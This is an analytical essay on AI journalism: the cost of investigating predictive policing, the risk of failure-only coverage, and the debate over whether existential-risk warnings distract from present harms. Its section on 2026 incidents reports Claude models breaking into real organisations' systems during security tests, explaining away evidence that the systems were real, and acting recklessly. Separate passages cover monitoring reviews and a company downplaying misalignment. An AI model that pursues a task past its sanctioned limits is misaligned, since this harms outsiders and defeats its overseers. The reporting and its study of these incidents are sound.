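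### Time, money and access

Few newsrooms could repeat The Markup's work. In *The Disparate Impact of Predictive Policing Software* (2021), The Markup described its earlier investigation of the same company as "a year and a half in the making". The reporters obtained the predictions only because Geolitica had left them on an unprotected server, which later became inaccessible. By the time they published the accuracy test in October 2023, the predictions were five years old, Plainfield had dropped the software and Geolitica was about to close.

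Fermiano and Goerg surveyed 90 journalists in 32 countries about what prevents in-depth reporting on AI. The most common answers were a lack of training in AI accountability reporting (53%) and a poor understanding of basic concepts (51%). Fewer cited a lack of newsroom awareness or support (39%) or difficulty getting data or sources (34%). This suggests training would help more than better access to data or sources, but half of the respondents had never written a story about AI, so many may not have faced a company's refusal yet. The respondents also volunteered for the survey, and the Pulitzer Center itself trains journalists who cover AI.

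Reporters can save effort by sharing work. The 2023 test reused predictions from the 2021 investigation, and The Markup released its data and code in *investigation-geolitica-plainfield*. Eckert is trying to get German technology journalists from different outlets to work together. Some checks need only arithmetic. Techdirt's *'Predictive Policing' Company Uses Bad Stats, Contractually-Obligated Shills To Tout Unproven 'Successes'* (2013) points out that a "13% reduction" in crime on one of PredPol's charts amounted to about one crime a day.

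Journalists can also investigate without a company's help. The Markup got its crime reports from the police through a public records request. Proof News put common voter questions to leading chatbots and asked more than two dozen election officials to rate the answers, most of which were inaccurate. Labour disputes can be another source. In the Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Nieman Lab's Andrew Deck has been tracking AI use in the journalism* (2025), Deck describes covering a union arbitration hearing about a Politico tool that generates policy reports that no human editor checks.

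These methods work much less well for a bank's credit software or an employer's system for screening applicants. Public records laws generally do not cover private firms, and outsiders cannot test these systems by typing in questions. The Human Error Project is especially concerned with this kind of profiling. Reporters on the beat will tend to cover police systems and public chatbots, partly because they can examine them.

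### Would a beat about failure miss real advances?

Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, told the BBC that journalists tend to focus on the negatives. She would like more headlines about using AI to develop medicines and research nuclear fusion. A beat that Di Salvo defines largely by failure could make this worse, even if every story were accurate. Suppose reporters test twenty hospital AI programs, find that seventeen work well and publish articles only about the other three. A patient who read them would have a badly distorted idea of medical AI.

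Journalists can also criticise technology out of habit. One expert told Fermiano and Goerg that some journalists call to ask why a technology is bad because they know they are supposed to be concerned but don't know why. The expert saw this as another version of the same superficial reporting. Sceptical claims need checking as much as enthusiastic ones. In the BBC's article, Mikael Kopteff, chief technology officer of the software firm Reaktor, says that AI programs can perform only "very specific tasks", which was already a poor description of chatbots that could translate, summarise and write code.

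Di Salvo's definition of the beat includes narratives with weak ties to reality, which covers claims that AI cannot do something it demonstrably can. He probably did not have such claims in mind, since the essay's examples are all of systems that do less than their makers promised or of fears he considers speculative. Reporters could improve the beat by testing claims from either side, publishing the results when a system passes, and repeating the test when a new version comes out. The Markup's method would have worked just as well if most of the boxes in Plainfield had contained the predicted crimes.

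## Does talk of existential risk hide the harms AI does now?

In the 2023 essay, Di Salvo makes three claims that need different kinds of evidence: that superintelligence will most probably remain science fiction, that stories about it hide the damage AI already does, and that tech entrepreneurs and policymakers tell these stories. Events since 2023 have made the forecast about superintelligence look much too confident, though they haven't refuted it. Experiments have found little sign that warnings of catastrophe make readers worry less about present harms, but no one has properly measured whether the warnings displace other reporting or political work. Entrepreneurs and policymakers did spread these stories, and so did many scientists.

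Existential risk from AI is the risk that advanced AI causes humanity to die out or permanently lose its future. Di Salvo calls such fears "entirely speculative" and links them to longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Longtermists do argue that extinction would also prevent the lives of everyone who might have been born later, which can make even a small chance of it seem to outweigh most present problems. But someone who thinks AI may kill everyone within 20 years can be alarmed without being a longtermist.

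### The warnings of 2023

Di Salvo was writing after months of public warnings about AI. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter calling on laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Signatories included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The letter raised near and distant dangers together, asking whether machines should flood people with propaganda and take over their jobs, and whether humanity should risk losing control of its civilisation.

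In May the Center for AI Safety, another American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Leading scientists and the heads of AI companies signed it.

In Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who studies media coverage of technology, collects examples of the stories that followed. *TIME* put "THE END OF HUMANITY" on its cover in June, and another headline compared evil AI robots to the Terminator. A *Guardian* journalist said that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on the best cases.

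Politicians were paying attention too. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public debates risk, mentions discussions in the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before Britain's AI Safety Summit that November. The article replies to an editorial in which *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. Di Salvo's complaint was therefore already familiar by the time of the essay.

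### Is superintelligence still science fiction?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit, makes one of the starkest cases for concern. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) define superintelligence as AI that substantially surpasses humans in all capacities. They argue that progress won't stop at the human level, citing the board game Go, where programs went within about a year from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. They also argue that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that with present methods these would very likely be the wrong goals, and that the result would be lethal. They think governments could still prevent this through drastic policy.

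MIRI's argument doesn't require a machine to be conscious or to hate anyone, so doubts about machine consciousness, though reasonable, don't rebut it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, has speculated that an AI with the simple goal of making diamonds might kill everyone because it could use the atoms in their bodies. Di Salvo's phrase "conscious and potentially hostile" describes the danger as films show it. Kayser-Bril also assumes that human-level AI would have to be sentient, and wrote in February 2024 that technology firms were "not remotely close" to building it.

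The later steps are harder to support. A program can improve at Go by playing against itself because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, but it can't practise governing a country this way. The probabilities are also opinions. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, has put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10% over 20 years, and at another time put the existential threat at more than 50%.

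The claim that AI won't stop at the human level has gained a lot of support since the essay. In November 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. The proof was found with the company's model Claude, and Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that computer checks of all 175,187 files finished with no errors. AI progress has also sped up. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thinks most of the increase probably comes from AI's help with the research.

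In mathematics, as in Go, a computer can check the answer, so this record doesn't show that AI will surpass people at everything. Superintelligence in MIRI's sense still doesn't exist, and Di Salvo's description of the present remains correct. But the forecast that superintelligence will most probably remain fiction forever looks less plausible now. Three years after the essay, a machine has helped to settle a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for 167 years, and anyone who still makes that forecast needs to explain what will stop the progress.

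### The incidents of 2026

Di Salvo also called the fears speculative, but one part of them no longer is. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. In the first account, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misbehaviour by the models.

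Anthropic changed its mind after a longer investigation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), it judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning different from what their developers intended. The models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic then used a simulated repeat of this kind of test, designed to provoke such behaviour. The worst of the models took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and two newer models did so in about a third.

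Anthropic found no sign that the models in these incidents had concealed anything, worked together or pursued goals beyond the exercise. The incidents were not attempts to seize power, and they support only the narrower worry that a capable system may pursue a task past limits its makers took for granted.

Even specialists disagree about how far this worry extends to catastrophe. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed Anthropic's view that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of their training or safeguards. This is limited comfort, because that reason weakens as models become more capable. They also doubted that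 Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was light and based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but removed nothing.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers a separate danger, that AI will speed up its own development. It agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

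Nobody can yet turn such findings into a probability of extinction. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of losing control of AI as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. MIRI's expectation that superintelligence would kill everyone goes beyond this evidence, as does confidently dismissing the risk.

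### Do readers stop worrying about present harms?

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of existential risk distracts people from the harms AI does now. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments they ran in 2024 with 10,800 participants. One group read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing would not affect the answers.

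Participants then judged whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely the harms were in the next ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed their view of *immediate* harms, compared with the control group. A negative number would support the distraction claim.

| Experiment | Participants | Capability (1–5) | Likelihood (1–10) | Impact (1–10) |
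| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2024 | 3,000 (US) | +0.18 | not asked | not asked |
| May 2024 | 3,000 (US and UK) | not asked | +0.36 | −0.42 |
| June 2024 | 4,800 (US) | +0.12 | +0.07 | +0.11 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, is statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi correct for the number of tests they ran, and it is in the opposite direction from a distraction effect. The fall of 0.42 in May narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance, and the larger experiment in June did not reproduce it. The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, but participants still considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

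The paper's title is firmer than its results. In the text, Hoes and Gilardi say more accurately that they found no *consistent* evidence of distraction. They also measured reactions to one short set of headlines, while newspaper readers may see such stories for months. Still, these are the best data on the question, and anyone who claims that doom stories make the public indifferent to discrimination has to explain them. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi concludes only that public debate should not be "either-or".

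Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who want the public to act on AI, similarly argue that campaigns about existential risk have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. If extinction warnings hold the public's attention so poorly, they are unlikely to be distracting readers much from the harms AI does now.

### Newspaper space and political attention

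Di Salvo has a good reply, which is that the essay says the warnings obscure public discussion, not that readers stop caring. A reader can remain worried about biased software in general and never learn that the local police have bought some, because the reporter who might have found out was covering existential risk. This reply fits the Hermes Center's study of Italian newspapers, which found that they presented risks as potential or existential and carried no accounts of abuse in policing. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence that individuals are not distracted, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

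The Italian study shows only that talk of existential risk and neglect of AI's present harms occurred together. Newspapers neglected policing software before anyone outside a few specialist circles discussed extinction. Kayser-Bril's team hoped to measure directly how much space newsrooms gave each topic, using a language model to sort over 30,000 articles from nine outlets into those about AI's proven capacities and risks and those about futuristic ones. The model made mistakes, and the team also found the categories hard to apply by hand, since some articles described the end of humanity and then explained that it was unlikely.

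Even a successful count could be misread. Suppose a newspaper published 100 articles about AI in 2022, 20 of them on discrimination, and 400 in 2023, 40 of them on discrimination. Readers would have twice as many articles on discrimination, even though the fall in its share of AI coverage from 20% to 10% looks like distraction.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines the claim that talk of extinction increased hype and investment, and so drew attention from present harms. For this to be true, hype must have risen, talk of extinction must have caused the rise, and the rise must have reduced work on present harms. The article finds the second step weak, because ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

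Politicians' time is limited as well, but the evidence that existential risk crowds out present harms is mixed. The European Union's AI Act, which legislators completed when the warnings were at their height, restricts face recognition in public places and regulates the most powerful general-purpose models. In September 2026 a US Senate subcommittee held a hearing titled "Rogue AI", where METR's president gave the evidence published as *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). The hearing may have left senators less time for biased credit scoring, but they were discussing things AI systems had already done, so it is a poor example of speculation displacing facts.

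### Who spreads the warnings?

The heads of AI companies who signed the extinction statement may have had motives besides fear. The Wire, an Indian news site, published an argument that warning about a hypothetical threat is much easier for AI's builders than dealing with the harms their products already cause. A product that might end the world also sounds powerful, which may appeal to investors.

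Many of the other signatories had nothing to sell. Bensinger and colleagues point out that the three most cited living AI scientists all signed. Bengio was a professor in Montreal and Hinton had just left Google, but Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist at OpenAI. Scientists like Bengio fit neither of the two camps in Di Salvo's essay. Some policymakers reject the warnings. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract from immediate problems, though it did not rule out catastrophe.

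Weiss-Blatt is at least as critical of doom coverage as Di Salvo, but she traces it to a different source, two overlapping communities. Rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong, try to improve their reasoning, and effective altruists try to direct money and careers to wherever they will do the most good. Effective altruist donors have put hundreds of millions of dollars into AI safety. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in 2024 that its ideas had clearly influenced leaders at at least four of the five biggest AI companies. Habryka had reason to exaggerate, but if he is even roughly right, the warnings began in a movement and spread to the companies, rather than starting as company marketing.

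Weiss-Blatt wants reporters to say who is giving a warning and who pays for their work. This is good advice for any source, including critics of AI, but knowing who funds a warning doesn't show whether it is correct. Weiss-Blatt dismisses the catastrophe scenarios as "riddled with holes" but explains little about what is wrong with them. Her politics also differ from Di Salvo's. She worries that doom stories lead to harsh restrictions on people who build AI, while he wants those people to face more scrutiny.

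In 2026 an AI company also had reason to play down the danger of its products. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reproduces a critic's complaint that Anthropic sent Congress a letter blaming the security incidents on the faulty set-up rather than on misaligned goals, and later retreated from this claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceded that the company could have handled the matter better. A reporter who assumed that AI companies always exaggerate the danger of their products would have been poorly prepared to question that letter.

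### Are the 2026 incidents AI errors?

The Human Error Project developed its concept of AI errors for systems that profile people, so the incidents don't fit it exactly, but there are similarities. One model attacked a real company partly because it had the same name as the fictional target, a mistake similar to a false match in a police database. The incidents harmed outsiders who had never agreed to take part. Human decisions also mattered. An outside partner built the tests, nobody specified which systems were off limits, and the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic gives its public products.

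Barassi's team insists that AI errors are more than technical glitches, a view that fits the September assessment better than it fits Anthropic's first account. But the team looks for causes in social inequality, while Anthropic looked for them in how it trains its models. Anthropic uses "biased reasoning" to mean reading evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue, not prejudice against a group of people.

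The team's idea of un-accountability applies more directly. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its study of AI research, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers. Readers therefore have to take part of METR's conclusion on trust.

A reporter on the critical AI beat could ask the same questions about the incidents as about policing software, and would need to be just as careful not to anthropomorphize. Anthropic admits that its first claims about what Claude believed were too strong because it relied on what Claude said.

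Experts' worries do not divide neatly into present and distant ones either. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose the three kinds of AI risk that concerned them most for the years to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with only 27%, followed by the centralisation of power and disinformation. All three are already in the news and could become much worse.

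Reporters cannot settle whether AI will cause human extinction by investigating past failures, because extinction hasn't happened and there are no records of it to request. But they can ask forecasters to name something they expect to see within two years and a result that would change their minds, then return to them when the two years are up. They should do this with Di Salvo's forecast about superintelligence as well as MIRI's.
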